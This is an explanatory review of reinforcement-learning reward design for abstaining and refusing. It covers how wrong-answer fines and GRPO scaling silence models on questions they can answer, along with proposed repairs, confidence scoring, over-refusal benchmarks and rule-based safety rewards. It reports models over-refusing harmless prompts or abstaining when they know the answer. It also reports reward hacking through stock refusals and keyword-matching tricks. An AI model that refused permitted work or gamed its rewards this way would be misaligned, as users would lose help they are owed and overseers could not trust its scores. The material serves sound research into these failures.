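The analysis assumes a network that tells questions apart by a signal with a limited range, such as a confidence score between 0 and 1, and adds an offset common to all questions. The shared offset carries the losses from hard questions over to easy ones, and the limited range prolongs the resulting silence by slowing recovery. When the researchers removed the limit in a simulation, the model recovered fully by about 10,000 units of training time.

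Finally, a developer can require the model to answer every question during training and report its confidence separately, then decide afterwards which answers to withhold. Because the model must always answer, training cannot teach it to stay silent. Che and colleagues recommend this fix.

The condition that answering every question loses points is easy to meet by accident. With a fine of 9, a model gains points by answering everything only if it is right on more than 90% of its training questions. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested lost points at fines of 3 and 9 even on the questions they chose to attempt. On AA-Omniscience, a public leaderboard with a fine of 1, Che and colleagues report that only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero at its launch in 2025. Models have improved since, and a developer's training questions may be easier than those in either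 test. Before a training run, a developer can tell whether answering everything would lose points by comparing the model's average accuracy on the training questions with L/(1 + L), where L is the fine.

### How GRPO erases the fine

The analysis so far leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the fine once answers are scarce.

Consider a group of eight responses to one question, with seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The rewards are seven zeros and −L, so the mean is −L/8. The wrong answer lies 7L/8 below the mean and each abstention L/8 above it, which makes the standard deviation √7 · L/8. The wrong answer's advantage is therefore

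(−7L/8) / (√7 · L/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

L has cancelled out, so a fine of 1 and a fine of 1,000 produce the same update. If the single answer is right instead, its advantage is +√7 by the same arithmetic. With a probability q of being right, the expected advantage of an answer is

q · √7 − (1 − q) · √7 = (2q − 1) · √7

This is positive when q is above 1/2 and negative when it is below, so the learned threshold is 1/2 and the effective fine is 1, whatever fine the developer set.

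The fine affects the advantages only in groups that contain both a right answer and a wrong one. If the model answers one time in a thousand, only one in 286 of the groups with any answer contains more than one.

On questions where the model is between 50% and 82% likely to be right, GRPO therefore discourages answers while they are common, as a fine of 4.5 is meant to, but encourages them once they are rare. If the policy has a separate gate for each question, these effects balance when the model gives on the order of one answer per group, so quadrupling the group size cuts the answering rate to roughly a quarter. How often the model abstains on these questions depends on the group size, which developers usually choose for unrelated reasons, and hardly at all on the fine.

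An effective fine of 1 may not prevent a collapse either. If the model is right on fewer than half of its training questions on average, training still pushes a shared gate towards silence.

Discarding the uninformative groups doesn't help either. When the model answers only one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight responses contain only abstentions and produce no update. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until it finds useful ones. This makes each update much larger, but DAPO has to sample about 125 groups to find a useful one. Che and colleagues prove that the two effects cancel, so for a given number of sampled responses, the reward pushes the model equally far towards silence with or without discarding.

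They checked the erasure by training only a small gate on top of a frozen language model, with groups of 64 and 256 responses and fines of 1, 4 and 9. When answers were rare, the size of the fine made no difference. The answering rate below which this happened fell by a factor of 3.79 when the group size quadrupled, close to the predicted 4. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a study of related rewards, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) also report that dividing by the standard deviation moves the threshold, and they train without that division.

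### Silencing a model that knows the answers

The main experiments trained every parameter of two open Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The questions came from the trivia collections TriviaQA and PopQA. Of the training questions, 80% were ones the model got right only 15–35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The fine for a wrong answer was 4.5.

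Each response had to begin with a symbol for either answering or refusing, and a refusal ended the response at once. Che and colleagues could therefore read the probability of answering directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the distortion it introduces could not have caused any collapse.

The table gives the median probability of answering on held-out questions that the model could answer reliably. The smaller model had 500 such questions.

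| | 1.5B, fined | 1.5B, control | 7B, fined | 7B, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Before training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| After 10 steps | 0.004 to 0.008 | 1.000 | near 0.0001 | 0.930 |
| After about 8,000 steps | 0.00002 or less | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The smaller model abstained on questions it could usually answer correctly, so a loss of knowledge during training doesn't seem to explain its abstentions. The researchers forced it to answer each question 256 times at several points during training. On average it was right 94–97% of the time, far above the 82% accuracy beyond which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

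The control runs used the same questions, the same random numbers and the same KL anchor. The only change was that rewards on the low-accuracy questions no longer contributed to the updates. The median stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs, so it was the fines on hard questions that had closed the gate on easy ones. (The control is no model to copy, since nothing in its training discouraged bad guesses on the hard questions.)

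The gradients at the end of training support the proposed mechanism. In the silent 1.5B models, the reward gradient had a norm (overall size) of exactly 0, and the anchor's gradient had a norm below 0.0000000002. In the control, the reward gradient's norm was 108 at the same step. The prediction about rising rewards had weaker support. Average reward rose over the first measurement window in two of the three runs, but in the third the collapse was over before the window ended.

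Even at the start of training, the 7B model answered only 51% of the questions it could get right when it had the option to abstain, compared with 91% when it didn't. It too collapsed within ten steps, and it abstained on almost every question for roughly 6,000 more. At some point between steps 6,310 and 7,943, it began answering again and its reward gradient returned to 131.

This is the late escape that the theory predicts, though the recovery was incomplete. The median answering probability reached 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the less-answered half of the questions averaged about 0.3. If a developer had stopped the 7B run at step 5,000, the model would still have been silent. The 1.5B models did not escape within 8,000 steps, but a single 7B run cannot show whether the larger size made the difference.

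### How far the result reaches

Che and colleagues built their training mix so that answering everything would lose points. Their experiments therefore show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often ordinary training data would cause it. Two published methods, TruthRL and TIAR, train on the same rule with a fine of 1, and both reduced invented facts without runaway refusal. As *TIAR* (2026) notes, that fine fixes the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are. At that fine, answering everything loses points only if the model is wrong more than half the time, and GRPO's effective fine equals the stated one. Che and colleagues think it plausible that answering everything would not have lost points on the data in those studies, but they did not measure this.

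Their proofs don't fully cover ordinary language models either, where answers and refusals depend on the same parameters and the signals inside the network have no fixed range. The evidence for such models comes from the experiments, which used one model family and short trivia questions. Marking errors probably don't explain the results. The researchers rechecked 3,600 answers by hand and found that the marking program had been too strict, especially on the hard questions, where true accuracy was 30–35% instead of 23%. Even after this correction, the penalties for answering every question would have clearly outweighed the rewards.

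Refusals in normal use also take more forms than a single symbol at the start of a response. A model may reason for a paragraph before giving up, hedge, or answer half the question. Che and colleagues did not test such refusals. Their full-model runs also used only one fine, whereas Kalai and colleagues want the fine to vary and each question to state it. A model trained on many stated fines would see some questions with no fine for a wrong guess, and that might keep it from learning to stay silent.

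Bottman and Oblomkov ran an independent test that is a little closer to normal use. They trained the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 on school maths problems and let it write "I don't know". At first, 70.1% of its answers were right, which puts the break-even fine at 2.34. In this setup and six others, built on logic puzzles and computer code, the model chose between a response with a fixed reward and a riskier one that was rewarded only if it was right. No run collapsed when the riskier response earned more reward on average at the start, and some avoided collapse even when it earned slightly less.

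Their explanation for such survivals is that training makes answers rarer but also more accurate, and answering recovers if accuracy passes the break-even point soon enough. They tested this on logic puzzles in which the safe option was an unproved claim that always received a fixed reward, while a harder response received more if a checker accepted it. At the start, the harder response had a slightly lower average reward than the safe option, and its use dipped and then recovered in all four runs. In four comparison runs, the harder response was rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start. Getting better at it therefore brought no extra reward, and its use collapsed in all four.

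A fine slightly above break-even may therefore be safe for a skill that improves quickly with practice, such as solving logic puzzles. It is riskier for trivia, because practice won't help a model work out a birthday it has never read.

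## Repairs that keep a model answering what it knows

A developer who worries that a model will stop answering can start by reducing the penalty for wrong answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a penalty of 1 and reduced invented facts with little loss of right answers. But when Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the same open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the same rewards (1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer), it abstained on more than half of their test questions. A smaller penalty is evidently not a complete repair, and researchers have also tried changing the reward for abstaining or removing the option to abstain during training.

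### Groups with no right answer

Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question and looked at the GRPO groups that affect how often a model abstains. Most of these groups contained only errors and abstentions. In such a group, an abstention always scores above average, so training makes abstaining more likely.

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a group discourages abstaining only if it contains more right answers than wrong ones. Such groups are rare early on, so the model learns to abstain before it has had much practice answering. When Gao and colleagues updated the model on 64 questions at a time, it soon abstained on everything and stopped learning. Larger batches kept it from abstaining on everything, but accuracy still fell early in training.

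Their replacement reward depends on the whole group:

| | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the eight is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None of the eight is right | – | +1 | −1 |

This makes the model more willing to answer. In this reference's own calculation, one response in a group of eight abstains and the other seven answer, each with probability q of being right. The abstention gets +1 only if all seven answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)⁷, while an answer gets +1 with probability q. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when q is above about 20%, or 22% after GRPO's scaling, compared with 50% under the fixed reward. The threshold returns to 50% if answers become so rare that a group contains only one.

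KARL therefore begins with a stage that keeps the model answering. For half of the questions, the model receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a group of samples with only errors and abstentions produces no update. The other half use the new reward, which keeps some abstentions in the samples. Midway through training, all questions switch to the new reward, and the model learns to abstain where it still fails.

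Gao and colleagues trained and tested on NaturalQuestions, a collection of real search queries. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, were:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| 1 for a right answer, 0 otherwise | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| New reward throughout | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
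| First stage only | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| KARL (both stages) | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

The new reward did little better than the fixed one when training used it from the start, so the first stage matters a great deal. That stage also needs its mixture of rewards. When it used the plain right-or-nothing reward for every question, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't bring abstentions back because the model never sampled any.

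KARL produces 7.8 points more right answers than the fixed reward, but also 5.2 points more wrong ones. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The trade-off was worse for Qwen2.5-7B, with 14.4 points more right answers and 19.1 points more wrong ones, so KARL scored lower even at a fine of 1 for each wrong answer. Gao and colleagues rank KARL higher on both models, but their reliability score gives zero both to a model that always abstains and to one that is always wrong. Their ranking is therefore less useful to readers who think a wrong answer is worse than none.

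The case for KARL is stronger on biomedical questions, which were not in the training data. Llama's rate of right answers on these questions was 18.7 points higher with KARL than with the fixed reward, while its rate of wrong answers was only 5.5 points higher.

The method also depends on the training questions and the group size. When Llama already got the training questions right about 90% of the time, nearly every group contained a right answer, and the model learned to abstain on only 0.5% of the test questions. With groups of four instead of eight, fewer groups contained a right answer, so the reward treated more questions as unanswerable, and right answers fell to 32.2%.

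### Adjusting the reward for abstaining

A simpler approach keeps the reward of 1 for a right answer and the penalty of 1 for a wrong one, but changes the reward for abstaining, r. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it is worthwhile when p is greater than (1 + r)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried four values of r on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. When they had to answer, the two models tested, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, were right 46.8% and 67.5% of the time, respectively.

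| Reward for abstaining | Break-even threshold | Granite: right / abstained | Qwen: right / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 0% | 60.6% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 78% | 55.7% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 41% |

Each question had four options, so a blind guess breaks even at −0.5, and neither model abstained there. Granite's abstentions jumped once the threshold passed its starting accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above all four thresholds, and its abstentions rose gradually. With only about 100 test questions, differences of a few points mean little, but a jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance.

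Tuning r can't help if the model never abstains. On open-ended maths problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training and never after reinforcement learning with r = −0.25. Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, training Granite on example answers after replacing a random 30% of them with "I don't know". With this step and r = −0.5, Granite abstained on 39% of problems. Wrong answers fell to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

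A single value of r also applies to easy and hard questions alike. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, set a separate value for each question when training search agents, which are models that look things up over several steps before answering. Their method, AWA-RL, pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for abstaining. Before training, they measure how often an agent trained without abstention gets each question right, p, and set

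base reward for abstaining = 1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

The exponent γ, called the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. For a question that the agent gets right 20% of the time, the reward for abstaining is 0.8 with γ = 1 but only 0.28 with γ = 0.2. If the measured p remains accurate, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward at 50% accuracy with γ = 1 and at about 25% with γ = 0.2.

During training, AWA-RL also compares the share of questions the agent abstains on, a, with the share its formula predicts, e. If a is too high, the reward becomes

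r = base − (base + 1) · (a − e)/(1 − e)

Suppose the base reward for abstaining is 0.28 and the formula predicts that the agent will abstain on 30% of questions, but it abstains on 65%. The reward falls to −0.36, so abstaining now scores worse than a wrong answer. A corresponding formula raises the reward towards 1 if the agent abstains too rarely.

The change of sign probably prevents a collapse. In a group of errors and abstentions, GRPO's scaling makes a reward of 0.05 for abstaining encourage abstention as strongly as a reward of 0.9, and only a negative reward discourages it. The drawback is that the agent sometimes learns to prefer a wrong answer to an honest "not enough information".

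Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages. Some agents began this training directly, while others first learned from 5,000 example searches by a stronger model.

| Starting point | Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| From scratch | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
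| From scratch | Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| After examples | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| After examples | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| After examples | Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

A fixed reward of 0.05 should make abstaining worthwhile only when the agent has less than a 5% chance of being right. But with this reward, the agent stopped answering, even though it could have learned to answer half the questions. After the example searches, the adjusted reward gave almost the same error rate as a fixed reward of 0.2, with 4.1 points more right answers.

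These results come from one model, and γ = 0.2 was the best of six values tried on the same benchmarks, so a new task would need its own search for γ. Zhang and colleagues also warn that agents often know less about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages. A reward based on past success would teach an agent to abstain more on those subjects and so over-suppress its answers about them.

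### Why the same fine gave different results

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and sometimes gave their models retrieved documents along with the question. With a penalty of 1, the break-even accuracy is one half. The fixed reward may have worked for Wei and colleagues because their models started above that accuracy, and caused trouble for Gao and colleagues because theirs started below it.

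The table tests this idea on eight examples from the three studies, all with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The second column gives accuracy on the questions the model chose to attempt before training, as an estimate of its accuracy if it answered everything.

| Model and questions | Right among attempts, before | Right overall, before | Right overall, after | Abstained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, medical exams (Jha and colleagues) | 71% | 65.4% | 55.7% | 16% |
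| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with documents (Wei and colleagues) | 56% | 49.0% | 50.4% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents (Wei and colleagues) | 53% | 48.8% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, medical exams (Jha and colleagues) | 48% | 44.8% | 15.0% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG without documents (Wei and colleagues) | 47% | 40.1% | 38.7% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions (Gao and colleagues) | 41% | 38.7% | 34.9% | 54% |
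| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without documents (Wei and colleagues) | 39% | 30.6% | 24.9% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions (Gao and colleagues) | 34% | 23.0% | 11.9% | 83% |

In these examples, all three models that started with accuracy above one half abstained on less than a third of questions, and all five that started below it abstained on at least 45%. This split would appear even if training worked perfectly, because a model that is right less often should abstain more. The change in right answers is a better test, and it shows a less clear split at one half. Llama without documents started below one half and gave almost as many right answers as before, while Granite started one percentage point higher and lost two-thirds of its right answers.

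Two other results suggest that starting accuracy isn't the whole explanation. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining to 0.5, the break-even threshold rose to 75%, far above Llama's 53%, yet the model abstained on only 34% of questions. In Gao and colleagues' runs, Llama had the same starting accuracy each time, but whether it stopped answering entirely depended on the batch size.

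One of Wei and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. When they used a simple rule-based program instead of a language model to mark the answers, Llama abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. A strict program marks some right answers as wrong, which lowers the measured accuracy that training responds to.

The most likely reading of the three studies is that starting below one half makes a large loss of right answers more likely, though not certain, but none of them tested this. Documents may help because the model can check whether they contain the answer, which makes it easier to tell good attempts from bad ones. A proper test would train one model with one penalty on sets of questions that differ only in difficulty.

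The conflict is also smaller than it first appears. On NaturalQuestions, the fixed reward reduced Llama's right answers by 3.8 points and its wrong answers by 43.8 points, which is an excellent trade-off for many uses. The fixed reward looks poor mainly when compared with the 56.3% that the same model reached when it was trained only to answer.

### Answering every question and reporting confidence

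Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every training question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1, and applying the threshold (0.82 for a penalty of 4.5) only at deployment.

The report needs a score that rewards honesty. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, is the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome:

Brier score = (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 0.7 gives an average score of 0.7 · 0.09 + 0.3 · 0.49, or 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.25, and so does reporting 0.5. The best report is always the true probability, and statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

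On its own, the Brier score would reward a model for getting worse. An honest report of q scores q(1 − q) on average, which is 0.21 for a model that is right 30% of the time and 0 for one that is always wrong and admits it. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward of α for a right answer, and the total becomes α · Y + 1 − (c − Y)². With honest reports, this averages

1 + (α − 1)q + q²

| Chance of being right (q) | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
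|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With α = 0, a model that is right less than half the time can earn more by giving answers it knows are wrong. With α = 1, greater accuracy always earns more, but the reward curve is flat at zero accuracy, so a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence has no gradient towards better answers. Any α above 1 removes this flat spot.

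Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models with α at exactly 1. They proved that this weight is enough to make the best policy one that gives the most accurate answer and reports its confidence honestly. Che and colleagues' stricter condition concerns whether training can reach that policy from the worst starting point, so the two results are compatible. Damani and colleagues also showed that with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, no fixed reward for right answers can guarantee that the most accurate answer gets the highest reward, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

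A weight of 1 worked well when Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with some of the supporting paragraphs removed. The model was right 62.1% of the time, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 3 percentage points. A model rewarded only for right answers was right 63.0% of the time, with a gap of 37 points. Using a separate model trained to judge the answers gave a gap of 7 points but required running two models.

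Che and colleagues set α to 2 and used the same mixture of questions that had made their models stop answering under the penalty. Coverage here is the share of reliably answerable questions on which confidence exceeded the threshold.

| | Coverage | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, before | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 1.5B model, after (three runs) | 0.78–0.81 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 7B model, after (one run) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

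The smaller model's confidence estimates are still weak, since reporting 0.5 every time would score 0.25. If the larger model's score comes from the same answers as the accuracy figure, it is less impressive than it looks, because reporting 0.94 for every answer would score 0.056. High coverage of easy questions also doesn't show how many wrong answers to hard questions would pass the threshold.

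A model's reported confidence can be accurate on average and still be of little use for choosing which answers to withhold. A model that is right 62% of the time and reports 0.62 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.82 would withhold all of its answers. In Damani and colleagues' test, a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The developer can lower the threshold without retraining, whereas a model that has learned to abstain needs more training to start answering again.

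Damani and colleagues' model wrote out its confidence in words and numbers, while Che and colleagues read confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component. Neither method guarantees a reliable threshold on unfamiliar subjects. On six other sets of questions, the confidence of Damani and colleagues' model differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, and the model tended to be overconfident. If it were overconfident by that much at a threshold of 82%, answers that just passed would be right only about 61% of the time.

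## Rewarding refusals of dangerous requests

A program can check a trivia answer against a known answer, but there is no such answer for checking responses to dangerous requests. Developers write a policy describing what a model should refuse, and human raters, fixed rules or a second model apply it to each response. Most requests to a public chatbot are harmless, but some of these look very similar to dangerous ones. For example, "How can I kill weeds?" differs by only one word from a question about how to kill people.

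Suppose training rewards a model for refusing a hundred prompts about hurting people, all of which contain the word "kill". The model could earn the full reward by refusing requests to hurt people, or by refusing any request that contains "kill". Because the same parameters produce the model's behaviour on every prompt, this training also makes the model more likely to refuse a harmless question about killing weeds. Training corrects this only if it also includes harmless prompts with similar wording and rewards answering them more than refusing them.

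Human raters can add to the problem by rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that this happened with an earlier Anthropic assistant trained from human ratings. The assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects at all, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

### How much safety data is too much

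The same thing happens when a model imitates examples, with no rewards or penalties. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 hostile questions that testers had put to an earlier model, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of them refusals. They added 100 to 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned three small open models on the mix.

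Without safety examples in its fine-tuning data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the data, made its responses much less harmful. With 2,000, or 9% of the data, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" In a test this small, that share could be off by about 14 percentage points, but it rose with the amount of safety data.

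Ordinary benchmarks showed no sign of this. As the number of safety examples increased from zero to 2,000, accuracy on a reading test went from 77.2% to 77.1%, and the share of responses that a judge preferred over an older OpenAI model's rose from 30% to 33%.

Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models refused harmless prompts that sounded dangerous because the training data contained too few such prompts. Another of their experiments also suggests that the models relied heavily on wording. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with malicious instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions.

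### Two reward tables

When rewards are explicit, we can calculate how cautious a model should become. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about images, using prompts labelled risky, benign or ambiguous. It compared two rewards, which score the decision to refuse or answer as follows.

| Label | First reward: refuse | First reward: answer | Second reward: refuse | Second reward: answer |
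|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Take a prompt that is risky with probability p and otherwise benign. Under the first reward, refusing earns an average of

3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5

and answering earns

−3p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 4.5p

Under the first reward, refusing is better when 9p is greater than 3, so p must be above about 0.33. Under the second reward, refusing earns 3.5p − 1.5 and answering earns 1 − 3.5p, so refusing is better when p is above 2.5/7, or about 0.36. The two rewards therefore encourage almost the same caution on clear-cut prompts.

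The row for ambiguous prompts changes far more. Refusing an ambiguous prompt scores 1.5 points more than answering it under the first reward, and 0.7 points less under the second. Suppose a prompt has a 20% chance of being risky, a 40% chance of being benign and a 40% chance of being ambiguous. Under the first reward, refusing scores 0.8 on average and answering scores 0.2. Under the second, refusing scores −0.28 and answering scores 0.10.

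The mix of training prompts also matters. One training set had 245 risky, 401 benign and 260 ambiguous prompts. Under the first reward, a model that couldn't tell them apart would score 0.73 points more per prompt by refusing everything than by answering everything. Under the second, it would score slightly more by answering everything. Even in the training set without ambiguous prompts, 36.1% of prompts were risky, just above both thresholds.

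Other terms in the full rewards shift these figures. Both rewards deduct 0.01 points per word, so a 100-word answer loses 0.9 points more than a ten-word refusal. That alone lowers the first threshold from 33% to 23%. Both also identify refusals by searching for phrases such as "unable to", so a helpful answer explaining that a driver in the picture is unable to see a cyclist would count as a refusal.

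The second reward halves the points in the table, which doesn't affect the threshold, and adds between 0 and 3 points for using the same words as a reference response. Using a quarter of the reference's words earns 1.5 points. The reference for a benign prompt is a normal answer, so a stock refusal earns few of these points.

### What the trained models did

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes with GRPO and had a much larger model judge the responses. The judge counted a response as reward hacking if it refused needlessly, gave a stock refusal or otherwise ignored the question, so the figures below cover more than over-refusal. They come from runs without ambiguous prompts.

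| Model size (parameters) | Hacking under the first reward | Hacking under the second reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models did better, but size didn't make up for a poor reward. Under the first reward, the judge scored 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses below the same model's responses from before reinforcement learning. The second reward cut this to 26.4%.

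The runs in the table had no ambiguous prompts, so reversing the ambiguous row can't explain the improvement. In runs that included ambiguous prompts, the smallest model's hacking rate was 48.1% under the first reward and 30.6% under the second, a drop of 17.5 points, compared with 17.1 without them. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the drop was 19.4 points, compared with 16.6. Reversing the ambiguous row therefore seems to have added little. The thresholds for clear-cut prompts barely changed either, so the points for matching a reference response are the most likely cause of most of the improvement.

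Including ambiguous prompts raised both hacking rates and refusals. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the design of the reward rather than the difficulty of the prompts. Their explanation fits the first reward, which favours refusing ambiguous prompts. But the smallest model's hacking rate rose almost as much under the second reward (5.1 points, compared with 5.5 under the first), which favours answering them. Some of the rise is therefore probably due to the difficulty of the prompts.

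A third reward used word matching to give extra credit for mentioning objects in the image. Hacking rates were two to three percentage points higher than under the second reward at every model size. A response can earn the extra credit by listing what is in the picture without using any of it to answer the question.

In a more extreme test, one exact sentence of refusal earned 5 points whatever the prompt, and most other responses lost 1. GRPO models hacked this reward in 48–53% of responses. The rate was 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight uses the sentence and the rest earn −1, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation, which erased the penalty for wrong answers, may offer some protection here. But it can't be the full explanation,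 because DAPO also does this and its rate was still 67.2% with the smallest model, though 45.5% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless prompts that sound dangerous and counting the refusals. Röttger and colleagues created XSTest, a widely used set of 250 such prompts, in 2023. Some contain a word with two meanings ("shoot a photo") or a figure of speech ("kill time"), and others ask how to kill a legitimate target, such as weeds. XSTest also contains 200 unsafe prompts for comparison, so a model can't pass by answering everything.

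OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger. A language model rewrote harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sound alarming, and the researchers made a separate test from roughly 1,000 of the hardest. They added 600 truly toxic prompts for the same reason that XSTest has unsafe ones.

A safety score can be misleading on its own. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's first training run on human safety ratings, which produced a model that had a "perfect" safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation.

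The cause was the training data for the reward model, which predicts human ratings. The data had equal numbers of prompts that called for a firm refusal and prompts that called for an answer. Every prompt in the first group came with a refusal that raters ranked highly, but only a third of those in the second group came with a refusal that raters ranked low. The data therefore contained three good refusals for every bad one, and the reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost the same as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of all its training data.

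To fix this, Mu and colleagues took every prompt that called for an answer and replaced one of its lower-ranked responses with a refusal from a list of about 50. The next model no longer refused everything, but it still refused 15% of harmless prompts in a human evaluation, compared with 2% for a model with no safety training.

### Scoring both kinds of error

Mu and colleagues then tried to design a reward that penalises both errors. They split their policy into short statements that a language model can judge true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology", "the response is judgmental" and "the response complies with the request". Rules then rank the possible combinations of these judgments. For a dangerous request, a brief and polite refusal ranks first, a preachy one lower, and a response with forbidden content last. For a harmless request, any refusal ranks near the bottom.

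The reward for a response is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, plus a weighted sum of the probabilities that each statement is true. To find the weights, the researchers generated four responses of different quality for each prompt and adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better response scored at least one point more than each worse one. During training, the model loses points every time it refuses a harmless prompt, regardless of which examples the raters saw.

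| Training | Unsafe content on 790 prompts flagged as unsafe | Harmless prompts refused, human evaluation | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 30.7% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings, corrected | 0.2% | 15.3% | 4.5% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 4.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 97.1 |

The rule-based model refused far fewer harmless prompts than the model trained on human ratings, but it was also less safe. The rates in the first column come from a version of the grader that supplied the training reward. Measured by Llama Guard, an independent checker, the rates were 14.3% with no safety training, 1.2% with human ratings and 4.8% with the rule-based reward. The order is the same, but the gap between no safety training and the other two is much smaller.

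The F1 score combines safety and helpfulness in a single number. If a is the share of responses without unsafe content and b is the share of harmless prompts that the model doesn't refuse, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that refuses everything has a = 100% and b = 0, so its score is zero. A plain average would give it 50%.

F1 penalises a model much less for refusing nothing. In the human evaluation, 283 of the 353 prompts were harmless, and a counts responses to all of them. A model that complied with every request would have a = 80%, b = 100% and an F1 of 89, only three points below the model trained on human ratings. If explaining how to commit a crime is considered much worse than an unnecessary refusal, the two error rates are more useful separately than combined in F1.

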